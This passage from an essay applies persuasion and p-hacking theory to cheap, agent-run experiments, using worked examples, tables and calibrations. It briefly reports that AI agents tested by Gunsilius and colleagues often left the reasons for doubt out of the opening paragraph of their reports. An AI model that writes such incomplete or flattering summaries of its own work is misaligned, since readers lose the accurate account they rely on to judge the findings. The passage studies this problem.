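Expected spending is at most the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. The expected number of trials is at most U/c, where c is the cost of a trial, so halving c can double the number of trials but does not increase the budget for them.

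This limit applies to the average cost of a plan, and a particular search can cost more. With U/c at 10, p at 0.8 and a standard of two, a search for a false claim takes ten trials on average. In about 38% of such searches, the sender needs more than ten trials and spends more than the prize is worth. It continues because it can't recover what it has already spent, and the prize is still worth the expected cost of getting the remaining favourable results. The limit also assumes that the sender judges its chances correctly, and an overconfident sender could plan a search that loses money on average.

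### How good the best result gets

Many senders report their most impressive result instead of counting favourable ones. If there is no real effect and each trial gives an independent estimate with normally distributed error, the best of n estimates grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

standard errors. The reason is that the normal curve has very thin tails. The chance that a single result exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so n trials will typically produce one result at the level where n times this chance is about one. Solving for x gives the formula.

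The average best result is about 2.5 standard errors with 100 trials and 3.9 with 10,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate an average of 4.86 for a million trials. They warn that the square-root formula is a poor approximation unless the number of trials is enormous. At 10,000 trials, the formula gives 4.29, while the true average is 3.85.

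Suppose the subscription offer has no effect and each estimate of its saving has a standard error of $2 per customer. The best of 100 independent estimates would show a saving of about $5, and the best of 10,000 about $7.70. Running a hundred times as many trials increases the false saving by only about half.

As the number of trials increases, the size of the exaggeration grows slowly, but the evidence appears much stronger. With no real effect, the smallest of n independent p-values averages 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 trials and 0.0001 for 10,000. A reader who ignores the other trials will think the second result is a hundred times less likely to be luck, although both are due to luck. The reader's error about the odds can therefore grow about as fast as the number of trials.

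Financial researchers use the expected best result as a benchmark for trading strategies. They usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which divides its average return (above that of a safe asset) by the volatility of its returns. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a log of 545 trials and a test period of 139 days. The best of 545 strategies with no skill would, on average, reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, far above that of any strategy in the study. The log later nearly tripled to 1,620 trials, which by the same formula raises the benchmark only from about 3.1 to 3.4 standard errors.

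These calculations assume independent trials. *VST* (2026), which describes a system for AI agents that search for trading strategies, reports on the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. Because the portfolios are correlated, a benchmark based on 852 independent trials is too high. Re-analyses of one dataset have the same problem, often more severely.

Selection can even help a reader who knows how many trials were run. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2020) finds that a decision maker can benefit from seeing selected results when the noise is normal. The best of 100 results varies less from one search to another than a single result does, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 standard errors instead of 1. A reader who knows there were 100 trials can subtract the expected exaggeration of 2.5 standard errors and get a more precise estimate than one honest trial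 would provide. If the number of trials is hidden, the reader doesn't know how much to subtract and loses this advantage. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, are studying how informative the best result remains when the sender pays for its sample and cannot make commitments.

Journals bias the average size of published estimates by favouring significant results, and p-hacking can increase or reduce that bias, according to *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026). Repeating a whole experiment until it gives a significant result always increases the bias. Making small adjustments to an existing analysis can reduce it when journals reject most insignificant results, because the adjustments push some modest estimates just over the significance threshold. These lower an average that would otherwise come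 mainly from estimates inflated by luck, although false positives still become more common.

Cai and colleagues assume that the cost of each new draw of data rises without limit, because researchers run out of experiment sites and risk their reputations, so any search eventually stops. This assumption is reasonable for field experiments but poor for re-analysis by an agent, whose thousandth regression costs about as much as its first. Felgenhauer and Schulte's model assumes a constant cost, which is closer to the agent's situation.

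### When the cost is close to zero

Felgenhauer and Schulte do not calculate what happens as c falls towards zero and the receiver raises k in proportion, but this follows from their assumptions. Let k = κU/c, where κ is a constant between 1 − p and p. If p = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, for example, the receiver requires 50 favourable results when U/c is 100 and 5,000 when U/c is 10,000.

The sender can first find out very cheaply whether the claim is true. Suppose it quits as soon as failures lead successes by m. If the claim is false, this happens after m/(2p − 1) trials on average. If the claim is true, the chance that it ever happens is at most

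$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m.$$

This chance shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the cost of detecting a false claim grows only in proportion to m. A sender with a larger prize should therefore use a larger m, but m needs to grow only like the logarithm of U/c, so the cost of learning the truth becomes a negligible share of the prize as U/c grows.

Once the sender is nearly sure whether the claim is true, it continues only if the average cost of collecting k favourable results is less than U. For a true claim, that cost is kc/p, or κU/p, which is less than U because κ is below p, so the sender continues. For a false claim, it is κU/(1 − p), which is more than U because κ is above 1 − p, so the sender quits.

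We can also rule out a more profitable plan that gets many false claims accepted. Let A₁ and A₀ be the chances that a true and a false claim meet the standard. Each favourable result costs at least c/p on average for a true claim and c/(1 − p) for a false one, so the expected payoff from any plan is at most

$$\frac{U}{2}\left[A_1\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{p}\right)-A_0\left(\frac{\kappa}{1-p}-1\right)\right].$$

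Both expressions in round brackets are positive, so the payoff would be highest if every true claim met the standard and no false claim did. Learning first and then deciding gets arbitrarily close to that payoff as c falls. The sender's best plan must do at least as well, so A₁ must approach one and A₀ must approach zero, which makes acceptance almost fully informative.

Solving the sender's stopping problem for p = 0.8 and κ = 0.5 shows how quickly this happens.

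| U/c | Standard (k) | True claims that meet it | False claims that meet it | Average trials on a false claim | Average share of the prize spent on a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 77% | 4% | 1.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | 98.4% | Under 1 in a million | 5 | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.6% | Under 1 in a million | 6.7 | 62.3% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 99.98% | Under 1 in a million | 10 | 62.5% |

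When U/c is 100, the best plan for a sender with fewer than 30 successes is to quit as soon as failures outnumber successes by three. Once it has 30, it needs at most 20 more and would finish even if it knew the claim was false. The sender almost never reaches 30 successes when the claim is false.

Making trials a hundred times cheaper, which raises the ratio of the prize to the cost of a trial from 100 to 10,000, only doubles the number of trials run on a false claim, from 5 to 10. Nearly all the extra trials go to true claims. The sender already knows these claims are true, but it has to keep collecting favourable results to convince the receiver. It ends up spending κ/p of the prize on each true claim, or 62.5% in this example, however cheap trials become. The receiver could reduce this waste by lowering κ towards 1 − p, but even at that limit the sender would spend a quarter of the prize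 on each true claim.

*The Whole Truth?* describes a similar mechanism in drug testing. When a test costs little and the company can suppress results, the company could in principle obtain any report for a drug of any quality. A favorable report is still informative because a company with a poor drug would expect to pay too much to obtain one.

The result is encouraging in theory, but in practice the receiver has to know U/c fairly well, because a mistake by a factor of two or three can turn near certainty into no information. If the receiver requires 50 favourable results because it believes the ratio is 100, and the ratio is really 250, the sender never gives up and the results carry no information. If the ratio is below about 65, the sender doesn't start.

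The result also depends on the trials being independent, so it describes fresh samples and new simulation runs much better than re-analysis of existing data, which is the kind of trial agents have made easiest to run.

### When the cost is exactly zero

Felgenhauer and Schulte find that persuasion is impossible when trials are unlimited and cost exactly zero, because the sender never has to stop experimenting.

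The standard that the receiver needs grows without limit as the cost of a trial approaches zero. If a trial costs a ten-thousandth of the prize, a standard of 5,000 separates true claims from false ones almost perfectly, but if trials are free, no standard works.

Computing always costs something, but the person using an AI agent may not pay for each run. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra until they reach a usage limit, and a researcher may run jobs on a cluster that the university pays for. The user's time and patience may then matter more than the price of computing.

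Persuasion is still possible in some models where trials are free. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender designs its own free tests but can run only a limited number of them, and it can sometimes do as well as if it had promised to reveal everything. Persuasion can also survive when the first test is public, as in the model by Dai and colleagues. The main results of that model still hold when each hidden test has a small constant cost. Persuasion breaks down at zero cost because of the combination of fallible tests, unlimited hidden trials and no public result.

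### When the report has to be short

A receiver that needs 2,000 favourable results may have no way to read them. Journals limit the length of articles, and a manager may read only one page. Suppose the report can contain at most K results. The receiver cannot then ask for more than K, and persuasion fails if

$$K \le \frac{(1-p)U}{c}.$$

With p at 0.8, a report with room for 20 results cannot persuade the receiver once U/c reaches 100, because the sender would then fill all 20 places even if it knew the claim was false. The receiver can no longer respond to cheaper trials by asking for more than 20 results, so the report eventually becomes worthless.

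Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that papers may have grown longer partly because research got cheaper. Between 1985 and 2009, the average article in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, grew from about 19 pages to 37, and the appendix's share of the paper rose from about 6% to 21%. Faster computers let authors run more robustness checks, so readers may have started to expect more checks. Other things also changed over those years, so the figures are consistent with the theory but are not a test of it.

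A limit on a report's length can also make a better method less persuasive than a worse one. Suppose a report has room for one result. An old method is right 80% of the time and costs 40% of the prize per trial. A sender that fails once has too little chance of success to try again, so the receiver can trust a favourable result and assign the claim a probability of 0.8. A new method is right 90% of the time and costs only 5% of the prize per trial. If the claim is false, the sender needs ten trials on average to get a favourable result, but these cost only half the prize. The sender therefore keeps trying until it succeeds, and the receiver learns nothing from the result.

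This gives a scientific community a reason to restrict the methods it accepts. Doing so makes favourable results harder to find, which can bring the required number back within the limit, but it may also exclude methods that would have been valuable if everyone had used them honestly.

### The same evidence from different senders

The value of the same evidence can fall sharply as U/c rises. With p at 0.8, three favourable results justify a belief of 0.91 when U/c is 6, 0.89 when it is 8, and 0.73 when it is 10. From 15 upwards, the belief is 0.5, the same as before any evidence. Halving the cost of a trial can therefore make these results worthless, for example by raising U/c from 8 to 16.

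Strictly, Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that a higher U/c never increases the belief that a given number of results deserves. It may leave the belief unchanged over some range, because the sender's plan changes in steps. They also show that both the lowest standard that persuades and the highest one that a sender will try to meet either rise with U/c or stay the same. (The effect of higher stakes can reverse if the sender also designs the tests: Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, find that decisions then improve as the stakes rise.)

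Everything so far assumes that only one answer helps the sender, but an editor might publish a convincing result in either direction. The sender could then collect results until one side has k of them and argue for that side. With k = 3 and p = 0.8, this takes at most five trials, and the sender argues for the truth 94% of the time. Cheaper trials do not weaken this evidence, because failures for one answer are successes for the other. They only make the research more likely to happen. Selective search is therefore most harmful when null results have no value to the person who finds them.

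### More than one possible outcome

The model allows more than one standard of evidence. With p at 0.8 and U/c at 10, a receiver that needs a belief of 0.7 could require three, four, five or six favourable results. Each is an equilibrium because the sender's best response to it justifies acceptance.

The sender prefers a standard of three, which gives it an expected payoff worth 2.1 trials, compared with 0.11 at a standard of six. The receiver prefers six because it then makes the right decision 87% of the time, compared with 80% at three, and because it wants to avoid accepting false claims.

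There is also an equilibrium in which the receiver always rejects the claim, because it assumes that the sender is hiding at least one unfavourable result for every favourable one it shows. The sender then has no reason to run trials, so the receiver never sees evidence that could persuade it. Both sides would be at least as well off in any equilibrium with a workable standard, but neither can move to one alone. A receiver that announces a standard must convince senders that it will accept claims that meet it, and a sender that presents k favourable results must convince the receiver that it would have quit if the claim had been false.

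## What changes when the sender can choose a more accurate test?

In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the sender can repeat a test but cannot improve it. Real senders often can, by adding questions to a benchmark, recruiting a larger sample or setting a stricter criterion for success. Felgenhauer and Loerke's model gives the sender this choice. The sender still runs trials in private, and designs each one after seeing the earlier results. The receiver sees the design of any test whose result the sender reports. In this model, lower trial costs lead to better evidence, and a single favourable result can be enough to persuade the receiver.

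### One pass from a strict test

Take a test like the prosecutor's, which always passes a true claim and passes a false one with probability q. If the claim fails, the sender knows it is false but still wants it accepted. Running the test again costs c and succeeds with probability q, so a rerun is worth qU and pays if qU is more than c. The receiver can therefore take a single pass at face value only if

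$$q \le \frac{c}{U}.$$

Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the prize is worth 10c, where c is the cost of one trial. If the test passes 10% of false claims, a pass raises the receiver's belief to 0.81. If it passes 11%, each rerun has an expected gain of 1.1c and costs c, so a sender that fails keeps trying until it succeeds. Every claim then passes, and the receiver's belief stays at 0.3. The receiver can see which test the sender used, so the sender gains nothing by choosing the less accurate one.

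The table shows the results when the sender chooses the least strict test that still persuades the receiver, who accepts once their belief reaches 0.5.

| U/c | False claims that pass | All claims accepted | Belief after a pass | Receiver decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 81% | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 30.7% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

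The first row matches the public-experiment benchmark because a trial costs half the prize, so a rerun isn't worth the money and secrecy makes no difference. Secrecy starts to matter once U/c passes 7/3. As trials get cheaper beyond that point, the sender needs a stricter test, and the acceptance rate falls towards 30%, the share of claims that are true.

The sender also gains from cheaper trials, even though the receiver accepts fewer claims. When q = c/U, the sender's expected payoff after costs is π(U − c), which rises from 27% of the prize when U/c is 10 to almost 30% when U/c is 1,000. The sender would still prefer public testing, which would give it 50% of the prize in the first case and almost 60% in the second.

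A sender that can choose its test spends much less than one limited to a fixed accuracy. When each trial is right 80% of the time and U/c is 1,000, the receiver must require more than 200 favourable results, and the sender spends at least a quarter of the prize to prove a true claim. If the sender can choose its test, it spends a thousandth of the prize.

Felgenhauer and Loerke characterise all the equilibria that are not *Pareto dominated*, meaning that no other equilibrium would help one side without hurting the other. In each, the receiver gets better information than it would from public testing, and the sender persuades it less often. The sender runs only one test in each, as Herresthal notes, but the test's accuracy varies across equilibria. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017) describes the sender's preferred equilibrium, in which q equals c/U. The receiver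 would prefer a stricter test. If it expects one, it can treat a pass from a laxer test as a sign that the sender is hiding a failure.

### Secrecy when trials are free

Hidden testing can force a sender to use a better test even when trials cost nothing. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, gives the example of a professor who wants a pay rise. The professor must show results in the order they arrived and may leave out only the latest ones. The dean initially thinks the professor's research has a 0.2 probability of being good, and gives a small rise if that probability reaches 0.4 and a big one if it reaches 0.8. The professor values the small rise at 1 and the big one at 1.2.

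In public, the professor would choose a test that passes bad research three times in eight, which earns the professor a small rise half the time. In private, a professor who passed this test would go on to run a perfect one, show the result if it was good and hide it if it was bad. A dean who saw only the first pass would therefore conclude that the second test had failed. To be believed, the professor has to aim for the big rise from the start, with a test that passes bad research only one time in 16 and earns a rise a quarter of the time.

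But receivers do not always gain from secrecy. Under general conditions, the sender in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* still does as well as if it had committed to reveal everything. In the prosecutor's case, the evidence would then have no value to the judge.

### What the test has to be like

Keeping q at or below c/U is enough to prevent reruns only if the test never fails a true claim. Most tests sometimes do, so a sender that has failed once may still think the claim is true, which makes a rerun more attractive. When U/c is 10, the limit on q is 10%, twice the conventional false-positive rate of 5%. But if the test has 80% power, a sender that starts with a belief of 0.3 and fails once still has an 11% chance of passing next time, so it tries again. A reported pass then justifies a belief of 0.81 instead of 0.87.

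The argument also holds only if a nearly perfect test exists. Suppose every available test passes at least 1% of false claims. Once U/c exceeds 100, one pass gives the receiver no information, and it has to go back to counting favourable results. It needs far fewer than with a cruder test, and 11 passes are enough when U/c is 1,000. If trials are completely free, only a test that never passes a false claim is good enough.

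The model assumes that a strict test costs no more than a lax one. This is unrealistic when accuracy depends on sample size, but the extra cost can be small. Suppose that each observation costs a thousandth of the prize, and that a claim passes only if every observation is favourable. Each observation is certain to be favourable if the claim is true, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is false. With seven observations, a false claim passes one time in 128, so the expected gain from rerunning a failed test equals the cost of 7.8 observations, which is more than the seven it requires. With eight observations, the expected gain falls to the cost of 3.9, so the sender stops after a failure. If observations become a hundred times cheaper, a test with 13 observations is enough to make reruns unprofitable.

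This calculation assumes that the sender pays for the whole test before seeing any of the results. If the sender can watch the observations arrive and start again after the first unfavourable one, the receiver has to require nine favourable observations instead of eight. If the sender can discard individual observations without the receiver noticing, the test offers no protection, because a sender with a false claim needs only about 16 draws to get eight favourable ones.

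### Where AI agents fit the model

An evaluation on fresh questions can come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose a developer says its model answers 80% of a certain type of question correctly, but the true figure might be only 70%, and a score of at least 75% counts as a pass. A model with 70% accuracy passes about 16% of the time on 100 new questions, but only about three times in 10,000 on 1,000 new questions. A reader can therefore trust one pass on the longer test as long as the prize is worth less than the cost of about 3,000 such tests. The extra 900 questions may cost very little if the developer can generate them automatically, and the reader can see how many there were. But the developer must draw new questions for every run. If it keeps adjusting the model to the same 1,000 questions, using that many no longer makes a false pass unlikely.

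Formal mathematics fits even better because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepts almost no invalid proofs. An agent can therefore fail a million times without weakening the proof it finally presents. It may also fail to prove a true theorem, but this doesn't harm the reader if false theorems cannot pass. The reader still needs to check that the formal statement means what the sender claims.

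The subscription offer from the beginning is a much worse fit. An agent can analyse the customer data more carefully, but all its analyses share any bias in how the company chose the customers. Suppose a worthless offer has a 10% chance of producing data in which every reasonable analysis shows a saving. Then q cannot fall below 10%, and a reader who starts with a prior of 0.3 cannot rationally raise that probability above 0.81 based on these data, no matter how much analysis the agent does.

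Shared errors also remove the pressure to choose a strict test. That pressure came from the temptation to rerun a failed test, but rerunning the same analysis on the same data gives the same answer. The sender will instead look for a different analysis, and readers can't tell from the design of the reported analysis how many others the sender tried.

### When it takes effort to read the design

Felgenhauer and Loerke's receiver sees the design of a reported test for free. Felgenhauer's later model has a receiver who sees only the verdict and must pay to find out how the sender got it. (He cites a survey of 562 American judges, 69% of whom reported recent cases in which jurors had fallen asleep.)

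If there is one public test and the sender can design it freely, persuasion fails whenever reading the design takes the receiver any effort at all. A sender who expected the receiver to read the design would choose the laxest test that still persuades. As in the prosecutor's case, the result of such a test leaves the receiver no better off, so the receiver would not make the effort to read the design. But if the receiver doesn't read it, the sender will use a sham test that every claim passes, and the receiver will ignore the result. Restricting the sender's choice can make persuasion possible again, as in Felgenhauer's example where the sender can use only a perfect test or a worthless one.

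Hidden testing also makes persuasion possible if testing and reading take little enough effort. A receiver who reads the report and finds a laxer test than expected can suspect that the sender also ran a stricter one and is hiding that the claim failed it. This suspicion gives the receiver a reason to reject the claim, which it would not have if it knew there was only one test. The sender therefore has an incentive to choose a strict test, which makes the report worth reading.

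The sender does best in the equilibrium where it first runs the test with q equal to c/U. If the claim fails, the sender sometimes runs a sham test and reports that instead. The receiver reads some of the reports that announce a pass and accepts the others unread.

In equilibrium, the receiver is indifferent between reading a reported pass and accepting it unread, so the cost of reading equals the share of reported passes that are shams multiplied by the loss from accepting a false claim. If reading costs 2% of that loss, 2% of reported passes are shams. The sender is indifferent about running a sham after a failure, so the cost of a sham equals the prize multiplied by the chance that the receiver accepts the report unread. If a sham costs a thousandth of the prize, the receiver must read 99.9% of reported passes.

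AI can reduce the effort of both writing a sham report and reading reports. An agent can write a convincing report of a worthless test with very little effort, so a receiver can safely skip almost none of the reports. An agent working for the receiver can make reading easier, which reduces the share of shams. Readers who look only at the opening paragraph would be easy to fool with a sham. The agents tested by Gunsilius and colleagues often left the reasons for doubt out of that paragraph.

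### When the sender can make up a result

A sender who uses a sham test still runs it, and a receiver who reads the test's design can see that it is worthless. In *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, Felgenhauer and Xu (2021) also let the sender invent a result that looks identical to one from a good test. The cost of inventing a result can include the risk of punishment. An editor publishes a surprising result if the reported test is accurate enough, but cannot tell whether the sender ran that test.

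Requiring a more accurate test can then backfire. Suppose a surprising claim has a 0.3 chance of being true, and a researcher gains 100 from publishing it if it is true and 70 if false. Running a test costs 28 and inventing a result costs 75. If the editor requires a test that is right 80% of the time, honest testing brings in an average of 33.8, which leaves 5.8 after costs, compared with 4 for inventing a result. The researcher therefore runs the test and gives up if it doesn't support the claim, so the editor makes the right decision 80% of the time.

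If the editor raises the requirement to 95%, a false claim is less likely to pass by luck, and honest testing leaves the researcher only 2.95. The researcher now invents the result instead. The editor publishes it every time but is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than rejecting everything.

A stricter accuracy requirement can also deter fraud. Failing a more accurate test is stronger evidence that the claim is false, so a researcher who values true publications more than false ones may decide that fraud is not worth the risk. Felgenhauer and Xu nevertheless conclude that the best accuracy requirement is never higher for methods that are easy to fake than for those that are hard to fake. They also warn that a proposal by 72 researchers to lower the usual significance threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 could lead to more fabricated articles.

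Cheaper tests can make honesty more attractive. If AI cuts the cost of the test in this example from 28 to 20 and the cost of fraud stays the same, honest testing is worth 10.95 after costs under the 95% requirement, and the researcher returns to it. But if AI also makes convincing fake data easier to produce, honest testing could lose its advantage over fraud.

### When secrecy leads to more testing

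Even when the accuracy of the tests is fixed, a receiver can do better if the sender tests in private rather than in public. Herresthal finds that this happens when three conditions all hold. First, the receiver would accept the claim without more evidence. Second, enough bad results would persuade even the sender that the claim should be rejected. Third, the sender favours acceptance so much more than the receiver does that it would not risk testing in public.

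Suppose a regulator thinks a drug has a 0.8 chance of being safe and approves drugs when that chance is 0.7 or above, while the company wants approval whenever it is above 0.3. The company can run up to three free trials, each right 70% of the time. One bad result would lower the estimated chance of safety to 0.63, two would lower it to 0.42 and three to 0.24.

If the trials are public, the regulator rejects any drug with two bad results, even if the third is good and the company still wants to sell it. The company therefore runs no trials, and the regulator approves every drug. If the trials are hidden, the company runs all three and withdraws the drug only if they all go badly. This stops 34% of unsafe drugs and about 3% of safe ones. Both sides are better off, although the regulator sometimes approves a drug that it would have rejected had it seen all the results.

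When the company wants approval regardless of safety, secrecy can also help the regulator, but it hurts the company. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability of safety at 0.4 and approves at 0.6, and the company can run two free trials of the same accuracy. If the trials are public, the company stops after one good result, which is just enough for approval, and is approved 46% of the time. If they are private, the company could show one good result whenever either trial succeeded, so that result would raise the probability only to 0.54. The regulator therefore demands two good results. The approval rate falls to 25%, and the regulator decides correctly 74% of the time instead of 70%.

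If trials were free and unlimited, the regulator would learn nothing from the second company's good results. The first company could find out almost for certain whether its drug was safe, and it would not want to sell an unsafe one, so the regulator could trust its application.

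## How much should a rational receiver discount when search is cheap?

The regulator in these examples knew how many trials the company could run. Someone reading an AI agent's report usually has to guess how many the agent could run, and the right discount depends heavily on that guess.

Sekeres's corrected belief depends on A₁ and A₀, the chances that a true and a false claim yield at least k favourable results in n trials. If the trials are independent,

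$$A_0 = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i},$$

and A₁ is the same sum with the power, β, in place of the false-positive rate, α.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, each experiment has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, and the report contains five favourable results. The table shows what a receiver that knows n should believe, and how many favourable results would raise its belief to 90%.

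| Trials run (n) | False claims that yield five favourable results | Belief after five | Favourable results needed for 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 98% | 5 |
| 50 | 10% | 52% | 7 |
| 100 | 56% | 16.5% | 11 |
| 200 | 97% | 10.2% | 18 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10.0% | 67 |

The correction hardly matters with ten trials, but with 200 the five results are almost worthless. The belief drops quickly in between, from above 90% at 28 trials to only about 50% at 50.

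Any fixed standard eventually fails in this way. Each extra trial gives a false claim another chance of reaching five favourable results, so A₀ keeps rising towards 1. A₁ is already close to 1, so the ratio between them also approaches 1 and the belief returns to the prior. Asking for 50 results instead of five only increases the number of trials this takes.

The standard therefore has to grow with the search. A false claim produces favourable results in 5% of trials on average, so a standard that grows more slowly than n eventually falls below the number expected by luck. The required share still shrinks, from 3 in 10 to 67 in 1,000, because luck averages out over a long search. Sekeres shows that if k stays at a fixed share of n, between the false-positive rate and the power, the receiver's belief approaches certainty as n grows. With a share of 40%, every ten extra trials make a false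 claim roughly 260 times less likely to meet the standard, while a true claim, which succeeds in about 80% of trials, almost always meets it. A long search can produce very strong evidence, provided the receiver knows its length and can ask for enough results.

When the number of reasonable analyses is finite, it determines the worst case. Five favourable results justify a belief of at least 98% if there are 20 such analyses, and at least 52% if there are 50.

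Sekeres points out that this protection applies to one hypothesis at a time. A false claim with 20 reasonable analyses has a 0.26% chance of producing the five favourable results needed to pass, but a sender who tries 1,000 false claims has a 92% chance of finding one that passes. How much this should worry the receiver depends on what share of the claims tested are true. If one in ten is true and the sender runs all 20 analyses on each, the receiver should be 98% confident in a claim that passes, however many others the sender tried, because plenty of true claims pass too. But if an agent generates claims so freely that only one in 1,000 is true, the receiver should be only 28% confident in a claim that passes.

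### When careful senders look like everyone else

Suppose that 10% of senders use agents to run 100 trials each, the other 90% run ten, and the receiver can't tell them apart. About 5.6% of false claims now yield five favourable results, nearly all of them from the senders who run 100 trials. The receiver's belief in a claim reported with five favourable results drops to 66%, or to 28% if half of the senders run 100 trials.

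The receiver has to average the chance that a false claim qualifies across all search lengths, and a few very long searches account for most of that average. Plugging the average search length into the formula instead would make the receiver too confident. In the first case, the average search is 19 trials, and the formula gives a belief of 98% for five results out of 19.

Careful senders' reports warrant a belief of 99.9% but receive only 66%, because heavy searchers, who make up a tenth of senders, produce 40% of the qualifying reports. An editor who publishes only at a belief of 90% or more would have to reject every report with five results once heavy searchers exceeded about 2% of senders.

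Raising the standard hurts careful senders. At a standard of eight favourable results, the editor's belief recovers to 86%, but about a third of the true claims from careful senders no longer qualify. To reach 90%, the editor must require 11, which nobody who ran only ten trials can supply, so every qualifying report comes from a heavy searcher. Careful senders who want to publish then have to search more, and if enough of them do, the editor has to raise the standard again.

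The editor can avoid this if it can tell the groups apart, for instance because the careful senders work in a field where each trial is expensive. Knowing which AI agent a sender used is of limited help. In the minimum-wage reruns by Gunsilius and colleagues, one agent reported between 12 and 1,252 specifications. If those were independent trials, five favourable results would justify a belief of 99.8% with 12 specifications and 10% with 1,252.

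### A journal that commits to a rule

So far n has been given, but in the working paper by Fishman and Sekeres, whose timing produced the 172-fold fall in cost, the researcher chooses it. According to dyb's summary, she does not know at first whether the claimed effect is absent, moderate or very large. She pays for tests one at a time and stops when another is no longer worth its cost. The results are correlated, so each test partly repeats the one before. She then reports whichever results give her the best chance of acceptance, and the journal cannot verify what she left out.

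The journal moves first, committing to a rule that ties the chance of acceptance to the reported results. Felgenhauer and Schulte's receiver cannot commit to a rule and only responds to the evidence it sees. Sekeres considers commitment a useful benchmark because journals and registries can sometimes bind themselves, but stresses that the working paper leaves out a researcher who chooses the hypothesis, or the list of reasonable tests, with the journal's rule in mind.

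Fishman and Sekeres first prove a limit on what any rule can achieve. If a journal accepts good papers with probability a and worthless ones with probability b, a standard measure of how well it separates them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

A journal's decision to accept or reject a claim cannot contain more information about whether the claim is true than the results the journal sees. For example, a trial with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power contains 1.91 units of information if the sender reports it whatever the outcome. Accepting 80% of true claims and only one in 1,000 false ones requires 5.03 units, so no rule can meet that standard with fewer than three such trials. Four are enough if the journal accepts when at least three succeed. Each result that a sender picks out of a long search contains less information, and no acceptance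 rule can recover what is lost.

The length of the report therefore matters as well as the length of the search. Fishman and Sekeres show that if the number of reported results stays fixed, or grows more slowly than the number of tests a researcher can run, the journal can no longer tell good papers from worthless ones. Felgenhauer and Schulte's receiver had the same problem with a report that had room for only 20 results. Being honest doesn't help the researcher, because a reader can't distinguish ten results reported honestly from thousands of sound analyses from ten picked because they looked good.

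### More passes or a stricter threshold?

Fishman and Sekeres find that an editor worried about cheap testing does better to ask for a larger number of significant results than for a lower p-value. In their model, a stricter threshold mainly leads researchers to search for longer. If a claim is false, a researcher needs 20 independent tests on average to get a p-value below 0.05, and 200 to get one below 0.005. But if a test costs 1/172 of what it used to, 200 tests cost about as much as one did before, so the stricter threshold hardly discourages anyone.

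A stricter threshold also rejects real but modest effects. Suppose a single test would detect an effect only 20% of the time at the 5% level, and every researcher runs 100 independent tests. A journal that requires at least 11 significant results accepts about 1.1% of false claims and 99% of claims with this modest effect. Requiring one p-value below about 0.0001 would also limit false acceptances to 1.1%, but the journal would then accept only 18% of claims with the modest effect. Counting significant results works better because a modest effect produces more of them than chance would, but rarely produces an extremely low p-value.

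Fishman and Sekeres propose a theoretical rule that requires a certain number of passes among a number of tests that grows as testing gets cheaper. They prove that it performs within a constant factor of the best possible rule.

Felgenhauer and Loerke seem to recommend the opposite, accepting a single pass from a strict enough test. But they let the sender make one test as accurate as it likes, while Fishman and Sekeres assume that each test carries limited information, so a researcher can add evidence only by running more tests. Fishman and Sekeres's assumption is closer to a regression on an existing dataset, where lowering the p-value threshold does not improve the data.

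### From 50 checks to 7,000

Fishman and Sekeres had agents build and run an average of about 60 alternative specifications for each of 103 papers from the American Economic Association's journals, to estimate how many passes journals would need. They had checked the method on 39 papers that human teams had already reanalysed, and most of the agents' t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) came within 0.5 of the human ones.

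The median paper reported 50 regressions. Fishman and Sekeres take that as the old standard and find that once tests cost 172 times less, keeping false claims at 5% of accepted papers would require 6,994 passing regressions per paper, about 140 times as many.

Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 robustness checks to argue that counting checks is the wrong approach. No author could usefully present that many, and no referee could read them. They recommend that researchers instead commit to a specification surface (a list of every reasonable analysis) before seeing results. They do not propose that journals adopt the figure, but dyb warns that people will probably quote it without that caveat.

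The figure is also rather fragile. The cost ratio comes from one timing, and almost all of the papers used observational data. The statistical model sorts results into three groups, and the group labelled null, about 62% of the total, centres on a t-statistic of 1.6. About 36% of results in such a group would be significant at the 5% level, compared with 5% if there were no effect and no selection. The calibration therefore describes a literature where even the weakest claims pass many checks, which may partly explain why so many passes are needed to tell them from good ones.

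Correlation between tests matters even more. Fishman and Sekeres put specifications in order and estimate a correlation of about 0.15 between neighbours, so they count each test as 0.85 of an independent one. In their model, the correlation falls to about 0.02 between tests two places apart. But every analysis of a dataset shares that dataset's sampling error. If the correlation were 0.15 between *every* pair of tests, the average of 7,000 results would be no more precise than the average of about seven independent ones, and further tests would soon add almost no precision. A journal could then demand any number of re-analyses without getting the evidence it wanted.

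### A critical value that expects p-hacking

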